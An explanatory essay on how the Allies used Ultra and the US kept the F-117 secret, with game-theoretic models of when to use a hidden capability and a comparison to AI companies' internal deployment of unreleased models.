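# Using a secret capability without revealing it: Ultra, the F-117 and internally used AI

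## Two secrets and the problem they share

A capability edge is something one side can do that its rivals cannot yet do or counter. States have sometimes hidden such an edge for years while using it or keeping it ready for use. The Allies did so in the Second World War with Ultra, their name for intelligence from breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. The United States did so in the 1980s with the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating return so little radar energy that defences detect it too late or not at all. Both secrets have been public for decades, so historians can examine how their owners kept them and what they gave up to do so. This history is useful for thinking about AI developers' more recent practice of using a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

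### Enigma and how the Allies broke it

The German military began using Enigma in the late 1920s. It was a keyboard machine that replaced each letter of a message with another, and Wilcox (2024) describes how it worked in *Solving the Enigma*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA). When a clerk pressed a key, electric current ran first through a plugboard, where a cable might swap the letter. It then crossed three rotors, which were wheels with 26 contacts and internal wiring, and each rotor changed the letter again. A reflecting plate sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard to a lamp, which lit up the cipher letter. The rotors turned as the clerk typed, so pressing A twice in a row would usually give two different letters. Codebreakers had long worked by counting letters, since some letters occur far more often than others in any language, but this was useless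 against Enigma because all the cipher letters appeared about equally often.

The recipient needed an Enigma in exactly the same state to read the message. Each day's key list specified the choice and order of the rotors, the position of a movable ring on each one, and the pairs of letters to join on the plugboard. The clerk chose a new starting position for the rotors for every message. Wilcox gives the theoretical number of possibilities as 3 × 10¹¹⁴, which partly explains German confidence, although Enigma was much less secure in practice than that figure suggests.

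Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. Marian Rejewski, whom the Polish cipher bureau hired in 1932, worked out the wiring of the rotors mathematically, with help from documents that an employee of the German cipher agency had sold to French intelligence. Reading messages also required the machine's settings, so the Poles built a device, the bomba, that searched for them by brute force. In July 1939, with a German invasion looming, they shared everything with the British and the French.

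At Bletchley Park, home of Britain's codebreaking organisation, Alan Turing designed a different search machine, the bombe. It started from a crib, a stretch of German text that the codebreakers guessed a message contained. The bombe ran through the possible rotor settings and discarded every one that could not connect the guessed letters to the intercepted ones. Gordon Welchman then made an addition that used the plugboard's symmetry (if A connects to E, E connects to A) to cut the surviving settings from thousands to a few, which staff could test one by one. The first operational bombes reached Bletchley in August 1940. They were used to produce decrypts, which were intercepted enemy messages turned back into readable text.

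This edge was fragile because it depended on procedures that Germany could easily change without knowing anything about the codebreakers. Around the end of 1938, the Germans began choosing their three rotors from a set of five. The bomba had needed six linked Enigmas and would now have needed sixty, more than the Poles could manage.

### What the Allies could read, and what it gave them

The German services used separate Enigma keys, often several each, and Bletchley's codebreakers had to break them one at a time. The results were patchy, as Hinsley (1992) shows in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. German air force decrypts came regularly from the spring of 1940, partly because of what Wilcox describes as lax habits among the operators, but little came of them for a year. There were many decrypts during the fighting in Norway and France, but the British lacked the secure communications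 and the expertise to use them. Hinsley also finds no substance in the claim that Ultra helped in the Battle of Britain.

The German navy was more careful. It chose its three rotors from eight and enforced its rules strictly, and the codebreakers made little headway until May 1941, when a British boarding party captured the submarine U-110 with its Enigma, codebooks and key lists largely intact. From June 1941 until the end of January 1942, Bletchley read naval traffic almost as it was sent. Then the Atlantic U-boats switched to a machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. Army traffic came last. Bletchley read the army's North African messages for about ten weeks in the autumn of 1941, lost them, and had a dependable supply only from June 1942. Even in June 1944, Ultra provided nothing about the German army for the first 48 hours of the Normandy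 landings.

Where coverage was good, the gains could be very large. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Over the rest of the year, the British used decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats, and the average fell to 120,000 tons. Part of the fall came because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credits Ultra with that too, since Germany was responding to attacks on Axis supply ships there that had been guided by decrypts. Before Normandy, the Allied estimate of the 58 German divisions in the west had only two errors that mattered operationally.

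Foreknowledge did not always prevent defeat. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan for Crete in good time and still lost the island, though the attackers suffered heavy losses. Hinsley judges that Ultra did not win the war but did shorten it, and that without it the invasion of France might have had to wait until 1946. He admits that such counterfactual history is dubious, and the shipping figures are much better supported than the 1946 date.

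### How the F-117 avoided radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. Most aircraft have curved surfaces and right-angled joints that send some of the energy straight back. Lockheed built the F-117 from flat, angled panels that reflected the waves in other directions, and covered them with a material that absorbed some of the remaining energy. Boyne's 2013 profile for *Air Force Magazine* also lists serrated edges on doors and panels, and a design that suppressed heat from the engines. The aircraft carried no radar of its own and flew only at night. Boyne traces the theory behind the panels to Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet mathematician, so the basic physics was not known only to Americans.

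Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the size an object appears to be on radar. Boyne gives the 66-foot-long F-117 a cross-section of 0.269 square feet, the area of a square about six inches on a side. The range at which a given radar can detect an aircraft shrinks much more slowly than the cross-section. It varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Cutting the cross-section to one ten-thousandth therefore cuts the range only to a tenth. Defenders still get some warning, but it may come too late to act on. Lockheed Martin's *What is Operation Nighthawk Landing?* calls the F-117 "nearly invisible to radar". Boyne says more carefully that radar could detect it but had extreme difficulty tracking it.

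### Two timelines, two meanings of "use"

Ultra stayed secret for about three decades after the war. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch credits Gustave Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham with starting the public revelations, which reached a wide audience in 1974. Bertrand was the French officer who had bought the Enigma documents in the 1930s, and Winterbotham was a British writer. The dates of the F-117's first flight, readiness and first combat come from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The dates for the start of development and the official public acknowledgement of the aircraft come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk*.

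| Case | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Spring 1940 | Bletchley begins to read German air force Enigma regularly |
| | June 1941 | Near-current reading of naval Enigma begins |
| | September 1941 | Bletchley first reads German army keys in North Africa |
| | February 1942 | Atlantic U-boats adopt the four-rotor Enigma; Bletchley loses their traffic |
| | December 1942 | Bletchley breaks back in |
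| | June 1944 | Allied forces land in Normandy with Ultra on German strength and positions |
| | 1974 | Ultra becomes public |
| F-117 | November 1978 | Development and manufacturing begin |
| | 18 June 1981 | First flight |
| | October 1983 | First unit is ready for operations |
| | November 1988 | The United States acknowledges the aircraft |
| | 19 December 1989 | Two F-117s attack targets in Panama, the type's first combat |

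Allied commanders acted on Ultra day after day, against an enemy who had good reason to wonder how they knew so much. The F-117 was ready for war for five years in secret, but on the public record it saw no combat until thirteen months after the US government acknowledged it. "Hidden operational use" therefore means fighting with the secret in Ultra's case, and flying, training and standing ready with it, mostly from a remote base in Nevada, in the F-117's. Evidence about how to disguise the source of a success in battle has to come from Ultra, because the F-117 had no known successes to disguise before 1988.

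### What there is to hide

The owner of a capability may want to hide that it exists, how good it is, or that a particular action relied on it. Some of these facts can stay secret even when others are known.

The plainest secret is that a capability exists. Before November 1988 the United States did not officially have a stealth attack aircraft. But a government can also announce an aircraft and keep secret how close it can fly to a given radar. Even a rival who half suspects that a capability exists may not know how good it is. By Wilcox's account, Bletchley was reading some U-boat traffic in the summer of 1941 at the same time as the Germans, so a German officer who thought that the British read an occasional message would have badly underestimated them.

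Reliance concerns whether a particular action depended on the secret capability. If decrypts showed that an area was important, the British might send a reconnaissance aircraft over it before attacking, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had prompted the attack. Such a cover, a false but believable explanation for an action based on the secret, does not hide the action itself. The Allies kept Ultra's existence secret by hiding their reliance on it, since enough unexplained successes would have suggested that the ciphers had been broken.

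### Why using a secret puts it at risk

Both owners faced the same difficulty. Each use of a secret capability brings a gain but may also reveal the source. In 1941, U-boats began sinking far less than before. This was the benefit of Ultra, but it also led Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, to suspect that the Allies were reading his messages. His superiors assured him that Enigma was secure, but he was not satisfied, and Wilcox presents the addition of a fourth rotor to the machine as his response. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes in the autumn of 1942, Bletchley still could not read their messages, and Allied losses rose steeply. Nobody can say how much of the rise resulted from the Allied successes of 1941.

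Saving a secret for later is also risky, because it may expire before it is used. In March 1943 the Germans brought in a new edition of the codebook for U-boat weather reports, and the captured copy that Bletchley had been relying on became useless. A decrypt about tomorrow's convoy battle will also be of little use next week. So instead of waiting for the perfect occasion, an owner has to decide how high the stakes must be to justify the risk of using the secret.

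The risk also depends on what a rival could do with the discovery. If Germany had discovered Ultra, it could have introduced new settings, rotors or procedures, some of them within days. An enemy who learned of the F-117 would still have had to find a way to track it. But each combat mission would take the aircraft over hostile territory, where a crash could let the enemy examine its shape and coating.

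### AI models inside the companies that build them

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not outsiders have access to the model or know it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only within the developing organisation. It also distinguishes internal deployment from development, when the system is not yet doing operational work.

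Companies often use their most capable AI models internally first, which invites comparison with wartime and Cold War secrets. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, pointed to an OpenAI model with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics that the company was not going to release for months. It called this hidden frontier both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. The version published by AI Frontiers also argues that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, a company may gain more by using it than by selling access to competitors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, also expects the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies developing them. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), leading AI companies privately told the NSA of unexpectedly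 fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and this stayed secret for months.

Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. These three unknowns are close to the division between existence, quality and reliance. But internal deployment is not secret by definition, and developers often discuss it openly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Outsiders who hear this know that internal use is happening, but they cannot tell how far the best internal model is ahead of the public ones or which of the company's results depended on it.

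## When to risk a secret

Cracked codes, new weapons and double agents (spies the enemy wrongly believes are working for it) all present the same choice between using a secret now and saving it for higher stakes, as Axelrod argued in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979).

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die game in which the player waits for a good roll and waiting costs money. Taking the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the highest average for any cut-off. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average because the wait costs more than the prize is worth.

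### What a secret is worth

In the die game the player stops once and the game is over. A real secret may survive being used, and Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built that possibility into a formula. They had in mind ways of breaking into a rival's computers through flaws that the rival has not yet found, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to computers. It needs six quantities, measured here year by year:

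- s, the stakes: what the owner would gain by using the secret this year.
- T, the stakes threshold: the lowest stakes at which the owner decides to use it.
- G(T), the average gain in the years when the stakes reach T.
- S, survival if used: the chance that the secret still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- P, survival if unused: the chance that it still works next year if the owner does not use it now.
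- w, the discount rate: what a gain next year is worth today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

Axelrod and Iliev call S "Stealth" and P "Persistence". They assume the owner knows this year's stakes and how often each level of stakes comes up, but not when each will come up.

Let V be the value of the secret to an owner who follows a fixed threshold. In a year when the stakes reach T, the owner collects G(T) on average and keeps the secret with probability S. A surviving secret is worth V again next year, or wV in today's terms, so such a year is worth G(T) + wSV. In any other year the owner collects nothing and keeps the secret with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

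V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

and collecting the terms in V on one side gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)].

The numerator is the average gain per year while the secret lasts. In the denominator, 1 − wP reflects what the owner loses to delay and expiry even if the secret goes unused, and the other term reflects the extra risk of using it.

The same reasoning shows how much each use must bring to be worthwhile. Using the secret now brings s + wSV, and holding it back brings wPV, so the owner should use it whenever s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value lost by using it. That loss depends on the difference between P and S, so it is zero if the secret is just as likely to survive whether or not anyone uses it.

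### The die again, with a secret that can survive

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a fair six-sided die, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, so that using the secret halves its chance of lasting another year. An owner who acts on a 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time. The numerator is then 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, so V is 5.77. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers V to 5.43. With the threshold at 3, each use reduces expected future gains by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of 2 is slightly too low to justify using the secret.

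The table gives V for every threshold, along with two variations. In one, the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the rare great occasion is worth far more than a typical one. In the other, the die is ordinary but S rises to 0.8, the same as P. Axelrod and Iliev print V for the ordinary die, and V for the doubling die follows from their formula.

| Use the secret on a roll of | Payoffs 1 to 6, S = 0.4 | Payoffs 1 to 32, S = 0.4 | Payoffs 1 to 6, S = 0.8 |
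|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more (always) | 5.47 | 16.4 | 12.50 |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 17.8 | 11.90 |
| 3 or more | 5.77 | 19.2 | 10.71 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | 20.3 | 8.93 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 20.0 | 6.55 |
| 6 only | 2.94 | 15.7 | 3.57 |

With the doubling payoffs, the owner does best to wait for a roll with a payoff of 8 or more, which makes the secret worth about 20.3. Waiting for 16 is almost as good. When use adds no risk, the owner should use the secret every year, and it is worth 12.5, more than twice as much as before.

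Waiting too long loses a lot of value in all three columns. With P at 0.8, an owner who waits for a six has only an even chance of using the secret before it expires.

A secret is more valuable if it keeps well (high P) or survives use (high S), but a higher P raises the threshold for using it, while a higher S lowers the threshold. Axelrod and Iliev vary P while keeping S at half of it. At P = 0.1 the owner should use the secret at once, however low the stakes, because it will probably be gone next year anyway. At P = 1 the owner should wait for stakes of 4. An owner should wait for high stakes when using the secret is likely to reveal it, when the secret keeps well and when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones.

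If rivals save their best secrets for the most important occasions, their usual behaviour is a poor guide to what they can do. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

### Putting numbers on S and P

The arithmetic is easy, but an owner rarely knows the inputs. Some benchmarks exist for software. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which would put P close to 1 for an attack built on one of them. As a guide to S, they cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks using previously unknown flaws. Nobody had comparable statistics for wartime ciphers. Bletchley lost access to the Atlantic U-boats' messages in February 1942, when the U-boats began using a fourth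 rotor, and anyone estimating P a month earlier would have had little evidence to use.

Misjudging the risk matters most when a few occasions outweigh all the others, which is also when an owner has most reason to keep a secret in reserve. Suppose the owner believes that S is 0.8 and so uses the secret every year, but S is really 0.1. On the ordinary die, the secret is then worth 3.85 instead of the 4.29 the best threshold would give, a loss of about a tenth. With the doubling payoffs, the same mistake reduces the value from 16.3 to 11.5, a loss of nearly 30 percent.

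Axelrod and Iliev apply their ideas to four cases but put no numbers on S, P or the stakes. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four unknown flaws at once, any of which someone might have found and patched, so P was probably low. Its designers took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months. Low P and fairly high S both favour early use, which is what happened. For Chinese cyber espionage against moderately valuable targets, they suggest that China may have expected a low P, or a high S against careless victims. That is plausible, but they infer the parameters from the timing. Almost any early use would fit the model if the analyst can decide afterwards whether to explain it by high stakes, low P or high S.

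In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China halted its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. At the time, China supplied 97 percent of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, and afterwards Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev judge this a mistake, because China made a modest gain by using a capability that was likely to last if unused (high P) and very unlikely to survive use (very low S). China's market share had never been secret, and other countries had tolerated their dependence until China exploited it. Using a capability can therefore destroy it by giving rivals a reason to respond, even when the use reveals nothing new.

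### Stakes that do not behave like dice

Both versions of the model assume that the owner's choices don't affect the stakes, as Axelrod states in a note. This assumption fits Ultra badly. When the British steered convoys around the U-boats in 1941, they changed the battle that followed, including where Dönitz sent his submarines and how hard he looked for a leak. The Allies also created the occasion with the highest stakes, because they chose when to invade France.

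An owner who can foresee a great event can compare its value directly with today's, rather than treat the future as a series of rolls. At w = 0.9 and P = 0.8, the value of holding a secret is multiplied by 0.72 each year, or by 0.37 over three years. When using the secret now would certainly destroy it, the owner should save it for an event three years away only if that event is worth at least 2.7 times as much as today's.

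Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that tomorrow's stakes normally depend on today's, since a crisis tends to get a little better or worse from one day to the next. This can affect the form of the rule as well as the numbers. Axelrod had proved that a simple threshold is the best policy in the basic model, but that it need not be in a broader class of models where the situation evolves from one period to the next.

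They also complain that "stakes" is defined so loosely that politicians could call every situation high-stakes, and that the formula has no separate term for the harm that follows discovery. Their example of such harm is the damage to relations between Washington and Berlin after Germans learned of the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev would count this harm as a reduction in G(T), and they concede that Stuxnet's makers may have given such harm too little weight.

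In Paulson and Griffin's own model, gains and losses begin at deployment. The owner gains while the weapon stays hidden and loses in every period after its discovery. If the gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the owner should deploy either at once or never, because waiting cannot improve the net result. They also let the gain move at random in 10,000 simulated runs of ten periods each. Small movements usually made the last period the best time to deploy, and large ones usually favored a date near the start. But they picked the best date after seeing the whole run, which a real owner cannot do. Their model also treats deployment as a single decision. Axelrod and Iliev's model is closer to Ultra, whose owners could act on one decrypt and not on the next.

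Axelrod credits William R. Harris with the point that if a secret's risk of expiring accumulates by the year, more of that risk builds up between important events in peacetime than in war, because the events are further apart. An owner who expects a long peace may do better to use the secret for something else, such as influencing the other side's defence spending.

The formula leaves out a related benefit, deterrence. V includes only what the owner gains by using the secret, so a weapon that prevents a war because the enemy knows about it would be worth nothing by this measure if it were never used. Axelrod and Iliev leave deterrence to a fuller treatment in which both sides make choices.

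### Suspicion that builds up

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, S, the chance that a secret survives being used, is the same for the tenth use as for the first. But an enemy who has suffered nine unexplained defeats would probably be quicker to suspect something. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang 2024) makes suspicion depend on what has happened so far. It starts from the scene in the film *The Imitation Game* where Turing promises to work out how often the British can act before the Germans notice.

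In each round, the owner of the secret knows what the victim is about to do. He can act on that knowledge and score 1, or deliberately miss and score 0. The victim thinks he is guessing and estimates his skill from his successes and failures so far. Her estimate is (α + successes) / (α + β + rounds played), where α and β act as successes and failures counted before the first round. Once the estimate passes a limit c, she cuts off contact permanently.

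With α = 1, β = 3 and a limit of one half, the victim starts with an estimate of 1/4. One success raises it to 2/5 and a second to 1/2, which is at the limit but not over it. A third success would raise it to 4/7 and end the game. If the owner misses on purpose instead, the estimate drops to 3/7, and his next success brings it back to 1/2.

Wang writes the limit as c = 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of failures the owner needs before each further safe success. At the limit, he can either take one last success now, worth 1, or fail m times and then take two successes in a row, of which only the second ends the game. If δ is the owner's discount factor, which plays the same role as w, those two successes are worth δ^m + δ^(m+1) today. If that sum is greater than 1, he does better to wait. He faces the same choice each time he returns to the limit, so he never takes the success that would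 end the game and keeps failing on purpose forever, with one success after every m failures.

If the victim tolerates a success rate of one half (m = 1), the owner will keep up the pretence only if δ is above 0.62. If the limit is one quarter (m = 3), δ must be above 0.82. At δ = 0.9, he would keep up the pretence against a limit of one in seven, but not one in eight. A very suspicious victim thus makes restraint less attractive, because the owner has to give up so much for each success that he may as well take what he can and be discovered. At intermediate levels of patience, he fails on purpose for one stretch, collects two more successes and lets the game end.

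The patient owner's long-run success rate is exactly c, the highest rate the victim will tolerate. But every success in this model is worth the same, which Wang acknowledges is unrealistic. If some are worth more, the owner should sometimes pass up a small gain even when he is well below the limit. The stakes threshold then helps him decide which successes to take, within the number the victim will tolerate.

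### An opponent who thinks

The victim in Wang's model only counts her opponent's successes and failures. As Wang admits, a real victim would probably notice her opponent repeating a pattern of three failures and then a success, which is not how a guesser behaves. The model's victim also doesn't consider whether an opponent who knew her moves might be failing on purpose.

Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, study a victim who does ask such questions. A prey animal listens to a forest that makes random noises. If a predator is present, each of its steps also makes a noise, and the prey cannot tell the two apart. The predator always steps when the forest makes a noise, because that noise completely hides its own. It only has to decide whether to step during silences too, which would bring it closer but add a noise that the prey would not otherwise hear.

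If the prey begins with little suspicion, a perfectly patient predator may be able to move only under natural noise and leave no trace. This is like using a secret only when an innocent explanation already exists. If the prey is suspicious from the start, the predator must also move during some silences, which makes a dangerous forest noisier on average than a safe one. Because the prey expects a lot of noise if a predator is there, she relaxes too much when a silence comes, and from then on the predator can hide perfectly. In the class of equilibria that Noor and Payró examine, the added noise makes a streak more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. An enemy who suspects a broken code might look for runs of bad luck with that property, but he would need to know what ordinary luck looks like, and in war that keeps changing.

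Other work on games where only one player knows the true situation suggests that this player should be unpredictable. *On Dynkin games with incomplete information* (2012) gives a small example in which two players choose when to stop a game and the informed one wants to keep the payoff low. If he acts on his knowledge at once, the other player can infer it from his actions. When the prior probability of one of the two possible situations is 0.1, acting openly gives a payoff of 1.9, and behaving as if he knew nothing gives 1.7, which is better for him. In general he does best to mix the two at random. In the repeated games of *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the informed player should either reveal a little through a random choice or reveal nothing, depending on what the opponent currently believes.

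A strict threshold looks risky against opponents like these, because if the owner seems lucky only when the stakes are high, the pattern is a clue. The owner could make the pattern harder to read by randomly holding back on some high-stakes occasions and randomly using the secret on some low-stakes ones. Axelrod and Iliev's formula does not include the losses from doing this.

### Whether people can hold back

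All these models assume that the owner can carry out the plan. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, tested this with a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. The seeker gains, and the hider loses, if they choose the same place. Some seekers can see the hider's choice before making their own, but the hider knows only the probability of facing such a seeker. After the first stage, the hider sees what the seeker did and decides whether to play the second. In theory, an informed seeker should find the hider immediately if the first-stage prize is large. If it is small, the seeker should choose as if guessing and wait until the second stage to use the information.

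A substantial share of the informed players failed to feign ignorance, even though doing so would have earned them more given how the hiders actually behaved. They failed despite largely correct predictions of the hiders' suspicion. Informed players varied widely in how readily they pretended, and they improved only moderately with practice. The hiders also judged the situation correctly and mostly responded well, which is a warning for any owner who counts on a gullible victim. However, a hider in this game knows from the start that she may be facing a spy.

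People can pretend very well when that is their only task. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, asked 1,001 adults to play a simple game both normally and while pretending not to know the answer, which stayed on the screen, and paid a bonus for convincing pretence. In Battleship, 500 people searched a grid for hidden ships. They needed 16.1 clicks on average when pretending and 15.9 when playing normally, leaving out 20 people who sank every ship without a miss. In Hangman, 501 people guessed a word letter by letter. They made 2.8 wrong guesses when pretending and 1.9 when playing normally, but their pretend games still had more wrong guesses on the words that really were harder. Pretenders also slowed down after a hit, as genuine players do.

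Incentives probably explain the contrast with Lee's result. Mazor and colleagues told their players to pretend and paid them for doing it well, whereas Lee's players had to decide for themselves to let a visible prize go. A commander with a decrypt and a convoy in danger is much closer to the situation of Lee's players, which is a reason to have someone else make the decision or to bind it by rules made in advance.

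When other participants watched replays and tried to pick out the pretenders, they were right 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. But the pretenders overacted. In Battleship, the difference in speed between their hits and their misses was almost three times that of genuine players. Their games also varied too little, with fewer lucky or unlucky ones than real ignorance produces. A simple statistical classifier, using only the speed of play and two measures of how sensible the guesses were, identified pretence 72 percent of the time in Battleship and 60 percent in Hangman. An enemy who reviews suspicious incidents one by one, as the human judges did, may find nothing wrong with any of them even though his records contain evidence of pretence.

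## How Ultra was used without giving itself away

Early one morning during the Allied advance into Germany, a decrypt showed a large concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. Before attacking, the American air command covering the area sent a reconnaissance pilot on a flight that included the woods. When he reported the vehicles, the command redirected a nearby squadron of fighter-bombers, and by the end of the day the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400. A postwar American study, preserved in the records of the NSA, lists this among the typical uses of Ultra. Because of the reconnaissance flight, the fighter-bomber pilots did not need to know about the decrypt, and the Germans had another possible explanation for how the vehicles were found.

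### From Bletchley to the commander

At Bletchley, the codebreakers of Hut 6 worked on German army and air force Enigma. The staff of Hut 3 corrected garbled passages in the decrypts, translated the messages and chose which commands should receive them. They reported facts and left forecasts to others. Operators then enciphered each translated message and sent it by radio to a Special Liaison Unit, a small detachment under Bletchley's control. Each headquarters entitled to Ultra had one of these units attached to it. Most of the men in them were British, even at American headquarters.

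The units at army headquarters used one-time pads, which are sheets of random key that sender and receiver use once and then destroy. A properly used pad is unbreakable but slow. Other units had Typex, a British cipher machine, and could handle at least three times as many messages with the same number of people. The rule that armies must use pads dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun a headquarters. It stayed in force in France and Germany, where that was much less likely, and some of the units nearest the fighting had to delay important messages while they waited for corrections.

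An American headquarters also had a special officer, called the representative, who received the messages from the unit. The unit normally delivered messages four times a day, but during operations it brought the most urgent ones, marked with four or five Zs, as soon as they arrived. The representative signed for each message and, after using it, destroyed it or returned it to the unit to be destroyed. He worked in a guarded tent or van, often with maps on boards that folded and locked. Each morning he briefed the commander and the few other officers cleared for Ultra, usually for 15 to 30 minutes, and they could come back during the day to go through the messages in detail.

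General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, defined this job in a letter of 15 March 1944 to General Dwight Eisenhower, who was preparing to invade France. The representative was to evaluate Ultra, help combine it with other intelligence, and advise on using it "in such fashion that the security of the source is not endangered". He served on the commander's staff but came from the War Department's intelligence office in London. According to the NSA study, this semi-independence helped him enforce the rules against officers who outranked him. Only two of the 28 representatives in Europe were regular soldiers, and lawyers were the largest group among the rest. In British commands, the ordinary intelligence staff handled Ultra instead.

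### Who could know

Churchill thought from the start that too many people knew about Ultra. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) quotes an October 1940 note in which Churchill complained of the "vast congregation" invited to study Enigma material. Within three weeks, officials had limited the recipients to thirty-one. A year later he objected that a summary of decrypts about fuel ships had gone to minor headquarters in the desert. He wrote that only the commanders-in-chief needed it, because they "can give orders without giving reasons".

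In the early years, British intelligence disguised the decrypts it sent to many readers as reports from secret agents, and invented a spy, Boniface, to account for them. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar study for the American board that oversaw communications intelligence, describes the results, citing John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker. Some readers knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes misused the reports, and Bletchley had no control over them. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". Boniface protected the secret by making excellent information look doubtful, which was a serious drawback for readers who had to plan battles. The British dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons unrelated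 to its value as cover.

By then the two allies had common rules. The U.S. War Department (1943) approved an agreement with Bletchley on 15 June of that year. It gave the Americans main responsibility for Japanese army and air force ciphers and the British main responsibility for German and Italian ones. The two sides would exchange everything they learned, and American recipients would follow the British security regulations.

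Those regulations normally allowed the commander of an army or air force to share Ultra only with his personal representative and his senior intelligence and operations officers. Recipients had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. The regulations also explained that local commanders could not set their own standards because the Allies would lose the source on every front if it were compromised on one. A general who risked exposing Ultra for a local victory would get all the benefit, while all the other Allied commanders would share the loss if he gave the secret away.

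Hiding Ultra from allies caused friction. The French First Army fought under an American army group that received Ultra, but no French officer was allowed to know about it. The army group estimated that the Germans facing the French had about a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French believed they were outnumbered four to one. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the American figures. When an urgent decrypt affected the French, the American officers usually managed to concoct a roughly correct story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance.

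The US Navy gave its commanders at sea in the Atlantic estimates of U-boat positions without telling them about decrypts. It pretended that the estimates came from direction-finding, in which several stations take bearings on a radio transmission and plot where the bearings cross. HistoryNet reports that Rodger Winn, who ran the British submarine tracking room, called such estimates "useful fictions". In the Pacific, the navy also disguised decrypts for its submarine captains, and sometimes padded the messages with American slang to avoid suspicion.

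### A second source for every action

The British regulations required commanders to ensure that the enemy could not trace an action back "to the reception of ULTRA Intelligence alone". A momentary tactical advantage was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk of compromising the source". Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, without also conducting appropriate reconnaissance. Pilots could be told only details that might have come from another source, and orders could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation.

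The restrictions on wording mattered because the Germans were reading some Allied messages. During the winter of 1942–43 they were decrypting convoy dispatches in an Allied naval cipher, according to *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, a chapter of a history by the US Navy's codebreakers. If a British signal repeated a decrypt word for word, the Germans might recognize their own message and realize that the British were reading their ciphers. An account published by Weapons and Warfare mentions four cases in which British messages repeated decrypts almost verbatim.

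Reconnaissance was the standard cover, but there were others. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium field howitzer ammunition for the German forces in the west. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours and, as cover, bombed at least two similar targets nearby. Officers could also attribute information from a high-grade cipher to a low-grade one, whose loss would matter less, or present it as an inference. For example, an air intelligence officer who knew from Ultra that German fighters were protecting jet airfields could present this as a guess, based on both kinds of aircraft always being up at the same time.

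The best cover story for Ultra was often a true one. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. An American intelligence officer, who was not cleared for Ultra and knew only of an airfield at Lessay, recommended bombing Lessay. The Ultra representative at the higher headquarters remembered from decrypts that a fighter unit was at Essay and that Lessay had been ploughed up. His headquarters advised against the raid and ordered photographs of the area the prisoner had described. They showed Essay and two more airfields, one of which had not yet appeared in Ultra, and American aircraft attacked all three the next day. The attack did rest on the prisoner's report and the photographs, although headquarters had needed decrypts to know that the prisoner was right about Essay. The NSA study describes Ultra as more valuable for guiding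 the use of other intelligence in this way than as a separate source of targets.

Sometimes no cover was needed, because the Allied air forces were already attacking villages a dozen miles behind the front every day. If a decrypt showed a German division assembling in one of them, an officer could add that village to the next formation's target list. Similarly, the predator in Noor and Payró's model steps when the forest is already noisy.

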